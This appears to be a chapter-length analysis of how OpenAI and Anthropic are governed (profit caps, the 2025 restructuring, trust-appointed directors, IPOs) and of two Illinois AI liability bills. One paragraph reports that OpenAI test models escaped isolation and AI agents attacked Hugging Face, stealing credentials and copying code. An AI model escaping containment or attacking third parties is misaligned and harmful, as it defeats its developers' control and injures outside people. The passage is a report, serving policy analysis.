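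## OpenAI: from a cap on profits to ordinary shares under a nonprofit

The Price-Anderson Act limits how much reactor owners can lose, whereas in 2019 OpenAI limited how much its investors could gain. OpenAI's nonprofit had a claim on all profits above that limit. OpenAI dropped the limit in 2025, and the nonprofit now owns ordinary shares instead.

### The capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its leaders soon concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so in March 2019 they set up a company that could offer stakes to investors and employees. OpenAI (2019) called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit,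 whose board also controlled the company.

OpenAI said it capped profits so that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

OpenAI relied on other rules to keep the company careful. Investors and employees signed paperwork accepting that the company's duty to its charter came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including those about payouts.

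OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 but was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* says that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and that Altman apparently described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". But The Economist reported in 2023 that the 100-fold cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025 under a rule change. At that rate it would pass 600-fold within ten years.

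### What the cap did to investors' incentives

TechCrunch noted when OpenAI announced the cap that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap made any difference:

| Result of a $10 million investment | Investor receives without a cap | Investor receives with a 100-fold cap | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10-fold return | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
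| 100-fold return | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| 1,000-fold return | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The investor can lose $10 million with or without the cap. If the company harmed millions of people, she would owe them nothing more in either case.

The 100-fold cap also barely changes how much risk an investor would accept. Suppose the alternatives are a 1,000-fold return and total failure. Without a cap, an investor who cares only about expected returns would accept up to a 99.9% chance of failure. With a 100-fold cap, she would accept up to 99%. A fivefold cap would lower that to 80%, so the lower caps on later investors probably did more to restrain them.

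A cap can make investors more cautious once the company gets close to it. Suppose the company could choose between a sure 100-fold return and an even chance of 400-fold or nothing. An uncapped investor would prefer the gamble, which is worth 200-fold on average. An investor with a 100-fold cap would prefer the sure return, because the gamble is worth only 50-fold to her. The effect disappears far below the cap. If the choice were between a sure tenfold return and an even chance of 40-fold or nothing, both investors would gamble.

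By 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, anyone who had invested at a valuation below $12.5 billion would have made more than 100 times their money on paper, before accounting for shares issued since. OpenAI had already removed the profit cap when the enormous success it was meant for began to look possible.

### Staff and the board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three of the four directors who made the decision were outsiders with no stake in the company. Formally, this was the arrangement OpenAI had promised, in which people without a financial interest made the final decision.

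Altman's dismissal put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Shares worth $1 million in the sale would have brought an employee only about $340,000 at the earlier price. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its offer made the threat believable. Altman returned after five days, most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and the share sale went ahead early the next year.

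Money may not have been the main reason for the revolt. Many employees admired Altman, and the board never convincingly explained to them why it had dismissed him. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the staff letter. The signers complained that board members had said that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That could well have been true under the terms in the purple box, but few employees seem to have accepted it once the company's destruction became a real possibility.

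According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The crisis is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react if directors halted a launch because they thought it could kill people. It is much stronger evidence that a board's legal control is fragile when most of a company's value depends on employees who can leave together.

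Equity also gave OpenAI power over its staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. The people best placed to warn outsiders about a danger could therefore lose their equity by doing so. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

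### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity without control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, objected. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge, and it completed the restructuring that October.

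OpenAI removed the profit caps and gave everyone ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft got about 27%, worth $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). Employees and other investors hold the rest.

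Altman had argued that caps made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. If competition ruled out extreme profits, the caps would never have limited anyone's returns, and investors would have had little reason to object to them. Yet SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, could cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors may have disliked the complexity of the capped structure, or they may have thought extreme profits likely enough to want a share of them uncapped. In either case, OpenAI was competing for investment with companies that had no cap.

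The attorneys general obtained several conditions in return for not opposing the deal. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
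- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that the foundation's control depends on its Class N shares, which only the foundation's board can decide to give up. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. These terms are stronger than a typical public benefit corporation's duties because they require directors to disregard shareholders' returns when making safety decisions, instead of balancing those returns against the public's interests.

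Musk, who gave the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, sued its leaders, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. A federal court in California dismissed the case in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, without settling whether OpenAI had wronged its early donors. The dismissal leaves the two attorneys general as the main people who can hold the foundation to its promises. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity.

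### Did the public gain or lose?

Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, defended the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, saying that the foundation kept control and gained "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, it might have waited decades for its money or received none. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI safety advocates, calls the restructuring a major loss for the public but acknowledges that the foundation can start spending sooner.

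Which side is right depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose that investors and staff could have received $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps (an invented figure, since OpenAI never published the real one). The nonprofit's share of everything the company eventually pays out would then be:

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
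|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The foundation is better off with shares unless OpenAI pays out more than about 1.35 times the capped claims. Beyond that point, the foundation gives up 74 cents of every additional dollar. In the last row, the difference is $73 trillion, more than half of what the world now produces in a year. OpenAI designed the caps for this outcome, in which a single company captures much of the world's wealth.

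Two details make the loss smaller than the table suggests. If the caps had risen by 20% a year, $1 trillion of capped claims would have grown to about $6.2 trillion after ten years, and the nonprofit would have done better under the caps only above $8.4 trillion. The foundation also has the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make the company worth at least $5 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) valued these rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. They restore part of the public's claim on extreme profits, but far from all of it unless they cover a very large number of shares.

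So far the public has received little of this wealth. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. It has since said it plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Not For Private Gain points out that $1 billion is under 1% of the foundation's holdings.

Altman has also looked for other ways to share the gains. In July 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth about $62 billion. As Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI has not ruled out taking the shares from the foundation, in which case they would pass from one public owner to another. A government that owned 5% would also lose money whenever its regulators delayed a profitable product.

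### How the foundation has used its control

When OpenAI announced the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Some evidence has since emerged from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. These delays affected what the company did before any harm occurred, which the profit cap is not known to have done. But their length and cost are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether the committee would prevail in a serious dispute.

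Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, reviewed the agreements in September and found that every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The foundation had no chief executive and, as far as outsiders could tell, no staff whose job was to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The campaign reads the record critically, but most of these facts are easy to check.

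The hardest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment. About 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and had stolen credentials and copied private code. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew. Its power to halt a release did not apply because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee can also review how the company develops models, but a few part-time directors can hardly follow daily testing decisions without their own staff.

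### Is a nonprofit that owns shares drawn towards risk?

By September 2026 the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. A nonprofit with that much money in one company has a financial reason to want it to take profitable risks. In the first worked example, a launch would either add $200 billion to the value of an $800 billion company or make the company worthless. A foundation with 26% of the shares would gain $52 billion or lose $208 billion. If its directors looked only at the endowment, their break-even risk would be 20%, the same as any other shareholder's, compared with 2.9% for society.

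Spending the $52 billion on curing diseases would justify very little extra danger. Society's gain in that example already includes every dollar that shareholders receive, and even if each dollar did three times as much good when the foundation spent it as when anyone else did, society's break-even risk would rise only to about 3.7%. Well-meaning directors might still point to the public benefit, which may make the danger easier for them to accept.

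The caps gave the nonprofit an even stronger financial reason to gamble. It received nothing until investors reached their limits, so it had little to lose if a gamble failed. In the earlier choice between a sure 100-fold return and an even chance of 400-fold or nothing, with $10 million invested, the safe option would have left the nonprofit with nothing, while the gamble would have given it an even chance of $3 billion. With ordinary shares the foundation at least has something to lose, although it still gets its extra shares only if the company is extremely successful.

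The restructuring agreements address this problem by forbidding directors to consider financial interests in safety decisions. That works only if directors can recognise the influence of $200 billion on their judgment and agree on which decisions are about safety, a category OpenAI has not publicly defined. It may be more reliable for the foundation to sell its ordinary shares gradually and invest the money elsewhere. It could apparently still appoint the board, since its control depends on the Class N shares. It would give up some profit if OpenAI did well, but its directors would have less to gain from any single launch.

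### Altman's shares and the stock-market listing

Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI. He told Vanity Fair in September 2026 that he had only a "tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment, and that turning down equity had been a mistake because it made people distrust him (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He has had indirect interests, such as the Reddit shares he held when the company signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024.

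A chief executive without equity gains no money when the share price rises and loses none if a disaster destroys the company, so how much risk he accepts depends on other motives. Altman said he does the work because it is the most interesting and influential job in the world. Someone with that motive could be as reluctant to stop as a large shareholder, and a profit cap would not affect him.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It has also been raising private money, and investors had sent $11 billion by early November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that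 the company had cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and lowered its valuation from at least $1.4 trillion, because demand was weak. Holding back a profitable product will be costly for a company that needs this much outside money.

Altman says the nonprofit will still govern OpenAI after the listing and that the mission will come before the share price. If the shares fall, he said, "then it falls." The Class N shares should let the foundation keep its legal control however many ordinary shares OpenAI sells, although Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm this. Employees may be harder to control. In November 2023 they were waiting for a single share sale at an agreed price. Once OpenAI is listed, they can see within minutes how much a decision to halt a model has cost them.

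## Anthropic: a public benefit corporation and a trust with power over its board

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started their own company the next year. They tried to change who makes the company's decisions rather than cap its investors' profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to consider people besides shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company, chooses most of those directors.

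### What Delaware law asks of directors

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing for its share sale, describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

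The law doesn't specify how much weight directors should give each interest, so much depends on how dangerous they think a decision is. In the first worked example, a launch with a 5% risk of disaster would cost society $215 billion on average, and directors who balanced everyone's interests should refuse it. If they believed the risk was 1%, they would expect the same launch to be worth $197 billion to society and could approve it in good conscience.

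A court would rarely replace the directors' judgment with its own. Under the Delaware statute, directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict when directors balance these interests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, both sit on the board and can vote on whether to hold back a profitable model, even though each owns about $20 billion of stock at the offer price.

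Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. People exposed to a danger have no claim under this part of the law, although they can seek ordinary damages if the company injures them. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If it is listed on a stock exchange, they need only $2 million worth of shares when that is less than 2%. The listing therefore made a lawsuit much easier to bring. In May, when Anthropic (2026) announced a valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. After the listing, about 24,000 shares at the offer price were enough, far less than the average employee's stake. A safety campaign could buy that many and sue, but it would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision.

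The law also requires the company to send shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has served its public purpose and the people it affects. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have it audited by an outside party. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

In practice, the law permits directors to be careful more than it requires them to be. An investor who sued Anthropic for delaying a lucrative model would have a weak case, as would one who sued it for releasing a model too soon.

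### The trust and the five classes of shares

Because the law leaves so much to directors' judgment, it matters who appoints them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who advised the company, describes a class of shares, Class T, that Anthropic created for trustees to hold. These shares let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also got advance notice of certain major decisions.

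Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the five trustees should have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen their successors since. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most board seats.

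By the time of the listing, the board had seven seats and the company had five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven cofounders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the cofounders | Certain limited matters | None |
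| A | The public, staff, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the cofounders can fill those seats. Without Class F they would have far less influence, since together they own only about a tenth of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public.

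Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the cofounders could give away 98% of their shares and still keep this control. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, Class F votes split in the same proportions as Class A votes. Class F disappears once the group has had fewer than three cofounders for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile buyer trying to replace them.

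Ordinary shareholders have almost no say. According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to take more risk, but it equally protects the founders from investors who think they are taking too much.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so to keep them accountable, the company from the start gave shareholders a way to override the trust. In 2023 it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. It did not publish the percentages.

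Critics focused on this gap. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, pointed out that the trust exists to oppose people with enormous financial incentives, so badly drafted terms could leave it without real power even if nobody had meant to sabotage it. A follow-up post on the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring. It reported that Class T would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that changing the provisions that protected it would take at least 75% of the board and a set level of shareholder support.

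In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum author loops (2026) examined the company's latest charter in October 2026 and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Loops reasoned that any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. On 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque.

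Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the prospectus lets the cofounders and employees, acting together, overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E, which Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes as covering specified protections. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that staff votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Outside investors can't win a general vote against the founders, so power has shifted from investors towards the people who work at the company.

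There is a serious case for letting someone overrule trustees. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) compares AI companies with the ice cream maker, which Unilever bought in 2000 while leaving its social mission to an independent board. The paper concludes that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. It says this danger can explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors a "kill switch" over its trustees. The switch existed before the listing. Fortune (2026) reported that the paper considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, where investors have no such switch.

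But Anthropic's founders and employees have so much of their own money in the company that they are not neutral judges of when the trustees have gone wrong. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, staff who stood to lose money had no vote, so they had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and they also have a vote. They could also use that vote to protect the trust, because the founders need their support to overrule it. No one knows how they would split in a dispute over a dangerous but profitable model.

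### How the trust has used its power

The trustees were slow to appoint a majority of the board. The charter entitled them to two of five seats from July 2024 and three from that November. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors had become a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis joined the board.

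That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another director appointed by the trust, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: the two Amodeis and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Dario Amodei would break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on their own, though the trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

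Their remaining appointees were Narasimhan, the Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. None of the three became known for work on AI safety, and neither did any of the current trustees, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, but he left in 2024 for a government job.

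Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust. In October 2026 the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; and Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 rescues. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

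Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may not be a serious weakness, because trustees mostly choose and supervise directors, and Bernanke presumably knows more than most people about firms that take risks when others would bear the losses. But trustees who can't assess a technical danger must rely on the company to tell them about it. Before new models are released, trustees have received reports by company staff on the models' capabilities and safeguards.

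The prospectus also says that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The Wall Street Journal article says the trust can block some major decisions, but there is no public case of the trustees blocking one or removing a director. Either no problem has been serious enough to require either step, or the trustees have been reluctant to act.

### The six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, ten days after the share sale closed, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

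Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continued throughout.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the length of the delay. A pause at one company cannot hold back its rivals, and Anthropic's own smaller experiments continued. However, the estimate does not cover how safe Anthropic's next model will be. Six weeks of better security could be worth having even if the rest of the industry does not slow down.

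The delay could cost Anthropic noticeable revenue. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower. The true figure is probably much smaller, because Anthropic keeps selling its existing models.

By delaying, a newly listed company accepted some commercial cost for safety, which is evidence against the view that public shareholders would make this impossible. Those shareholders had no votes to stop it, and Delaware law would have made it hard for them to sue. The delay is much weaker evidence that the trust can restrain the company. Amodei, the chief executive, announced it, and founders who controlled the company without a trust could have done the same. The trustees may have pressed for the delay in private, but we can't infer from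 his decision what would happen if he wanted to go ahead and they did not.

### Does commercial success pay for safety?

Anthropic argues that it has to succeed commercially to do its safety work. The most capable models can't be studied until someone builds them, and building them costs billions of dollars. On this view, uncapped profits are useful because they attract that money. Anthropic also argues that a leading company can set standards that rivals and governments copy, and that less careful people would build the same systems if careful people refused to compete.

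The company's finances give this argument some support. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale alongside it, and Mowshowitz says it already had roughly $131 billion. The total would be about $248 billion, enough to postpone a training run and still pay its staff.

But Zinner puts Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its cash would cover that year's payments about three and a half times over, but little more than a quarter of the total. Anthropic can therefore get through a short pause much more easily than a long one, because it needs to keep selling better models to meet the later payments.

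Some of this pressure comes from companies that own Anthropic shares but can't vote them. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, all of it in Class N. Zinner points out that suppliers also have contracts governing when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Suppliers can enforce these contracts without a vote, but there is no evidence that any has used them to make Anthropic hurry.

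Mowshowitz worries more about what the prospectus says about competitors. He reads it as committing Anthropic to host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to follow its other proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry takes part. The company also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its AI systems to build better ones, which is called recursive self-improvement. The racers in Tan's model reason the same way. The November delay went further than Mowshowitz's reading would suggest, but it was short, and he wrote before Amodei announced it.

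Anthropic's position may be sincere, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed with their model. They also found that a convincing promise to move slowly would slow competitors too, which suggests a use for the trust that Anthropic has not found. Such a promise would be easier to believe if it were enforced by people without shares, who would gain no money by breaking it. The trustees have no authority over strategy, so they can't make that promise themselves. They would have to appoint directors willing to make it, and the founders and staff would have to not interfere.

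### What trustees without shares change

A trustee who owns no shares has no financial reason to accept more risk than society should, but she may still do so because she underestimates the danger, admires the founders, or enjoys helping to oversee one of the world's most important companies. A disclosure of her investments would reveal none of this. She also decides only who sits on the board, while the executives who run the company and the employees who tell them whether a model is safe still own shares.

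The trust does have an advantage over any scheme that relies on damages, because it can act before anyone is hurt and would work just as well against a risk of extinction, after which nobody could sue. If a successful launch were worth $300 billion to society, as in the first worked example, a trustee who valued each life at $1 million would refuse it if the risk of extinction exceeded about 0.004%, however much money the company had.

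If the launch goes ahead, though, the trust does not change who bears the losses. Shareholders still keep the profits and can lose no more than their stake, and victims bear the rest of the damage. Before the listing, Anthropic set aside about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, in a Public Benefit Fund for charitable gifts and other support for its mission. The fund gives the public a small part of the gains, but it would be a poor source of compensation because it holds Anthropic shares, which would lose most of their value in a disaster that ruined the company.

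## Two Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation may be able to stop a dangerous launch, but if it goes ahead, what victims can claim in the United States depends mostly on state law. In early 2026 the Illinois Senate considered SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over some of the worst disasters, and SB 3261, which would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it and supported SB 3261.

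### What SB 3444 would have protected

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described it as an OpenAI initiative. The bill covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing power. Such a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions.

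A critical harm occurs when a frontier model causes or materially enables at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or property damage of $1 billion or more. The harm must also come from either someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. Some news reports left out this second requirement, which made the liability shield sound broader than it was. If criminals directed a model to shut down a power grid, or doctors relied on its faulty advice, the bill would not have protected the developer.

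To qualify for protection, a developer must:

- not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- have published a report at release that summarises its safety tests and what it did about any risks.

The protocol must cover seven topics, including how the developer tests for critical harms and how it protects its models from theft, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer has to say "whether and how" it will use outside testers, so it could say it won't. It may redact trade secrets, and nobody audits what it publishes. It doesn't have to publish anything for a new model if it has no reason to expect that model to differ materially from one it has already evaluated.

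Victims could still have sued a developer that failed to meet these conditions. They could also have sued anyone else responsible, such as the attacker or a business that used the model carelessly, but few of these defendants would have as much money as the developer.

### A case with 500 deaths

Suppose a company checks whether a new model will help people make chemical weapons, but carelessly tries only simple questions in English. Its published protocol requires nothing more, and its staff believe the model is safe. Extremists then question the model in another language, make a nerve agent and kill 500 people. The company was careless but not reckless, because recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

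Under ordinary negligence law, the families would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have tested more thoroughly and that better testing would have prevented the attack. The company would probably reply that the extremists caused the deaths. Courts have little experience with such claims, so the families might well lose. If they won $10 million for each death, the company would owe $5 billion, whereas under SB 3444 it would owe nothing.

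Under the bill, the company would not have been liable for the attack. If the attack had been smaller, killing 80 people and seriously injuring nobody else, it would not have counted as a critical harm, and the company could have owed $800 million.

The shield would also have changed the company's incentives before the attack. Suppose thorough testing costs $10 million and cuts the chance of the attack from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents $25 million of harm on average. Suppose also that the families would have a 40% chance of winning their case if the company skimped on testing. Under negligence law, a company that skimps would pay an average of $20 million in damages (1% × 40% × $5 billion), twice the cost of thorough testing, while a careful company would owe nothing. Under SB 3444, thorough testing would save the company nothing in damages, although the company might still do it to protect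 its reputation.

The recklessness test could even discourage companies from looking for dangers, since a company that looks less closely knows of fewer risks it could be accused of ignoring. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on a company's state of mind. She thought the bill set the bar "very low".

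SB 3444 would have removed liability for disasters starting at 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The biggest companies could easily pay for many of these, although a common doubt about liability is that companies can't pay for the largest disasters. For example, $5 billion is only about 0.3% of what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

### What SB 3261 would have required

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, another Democrat, sponsored SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Its rules on catastrophic risk apply mainly to frontier developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. These developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures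 more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Unlike SB 3444, it explicitly includes incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control.

Its strongest provision forbids a large developer to "use or deploy a frontier model" if that would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The ban applies before anyone is hurt, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. But the bill doesn't define "unreasonable", so the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a particular model was too dangerous.

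A large developer would owe at most $1 million per violation, a small sum compared with the $200 billion that the launch in the first worked example would bring its shareholders. The money would go to the state rather than to victims. Munis reported that developers would be liable if their models harmed a child, but the bill's text gives families no new right to damages. It also leaves existing rights in place, so the families of the 500 could still sue for negligence and try to use a violation of the ban as evidence that the company had been careless.

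### OpenAI's change of position and the law that passed

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in April. She warned that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety" and said that state laws should lead towards a federal standard, according to PPC Land (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported approaches like this because they reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. These are reasons to have one set of safety rules, but not to make careless developers immune from lawsuits. Immunity in Illinois alone would also have made state laws less consistent.

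Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This slightly overstated its protection, since reckless developers would have remained liable. Gabriel Weil, whose work on tort law appeared earlier, said the bill offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, cited the group's own poll, in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as he described it, was broader than the bill, which exempted companies only in some cases. By mid-April even Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping protection.

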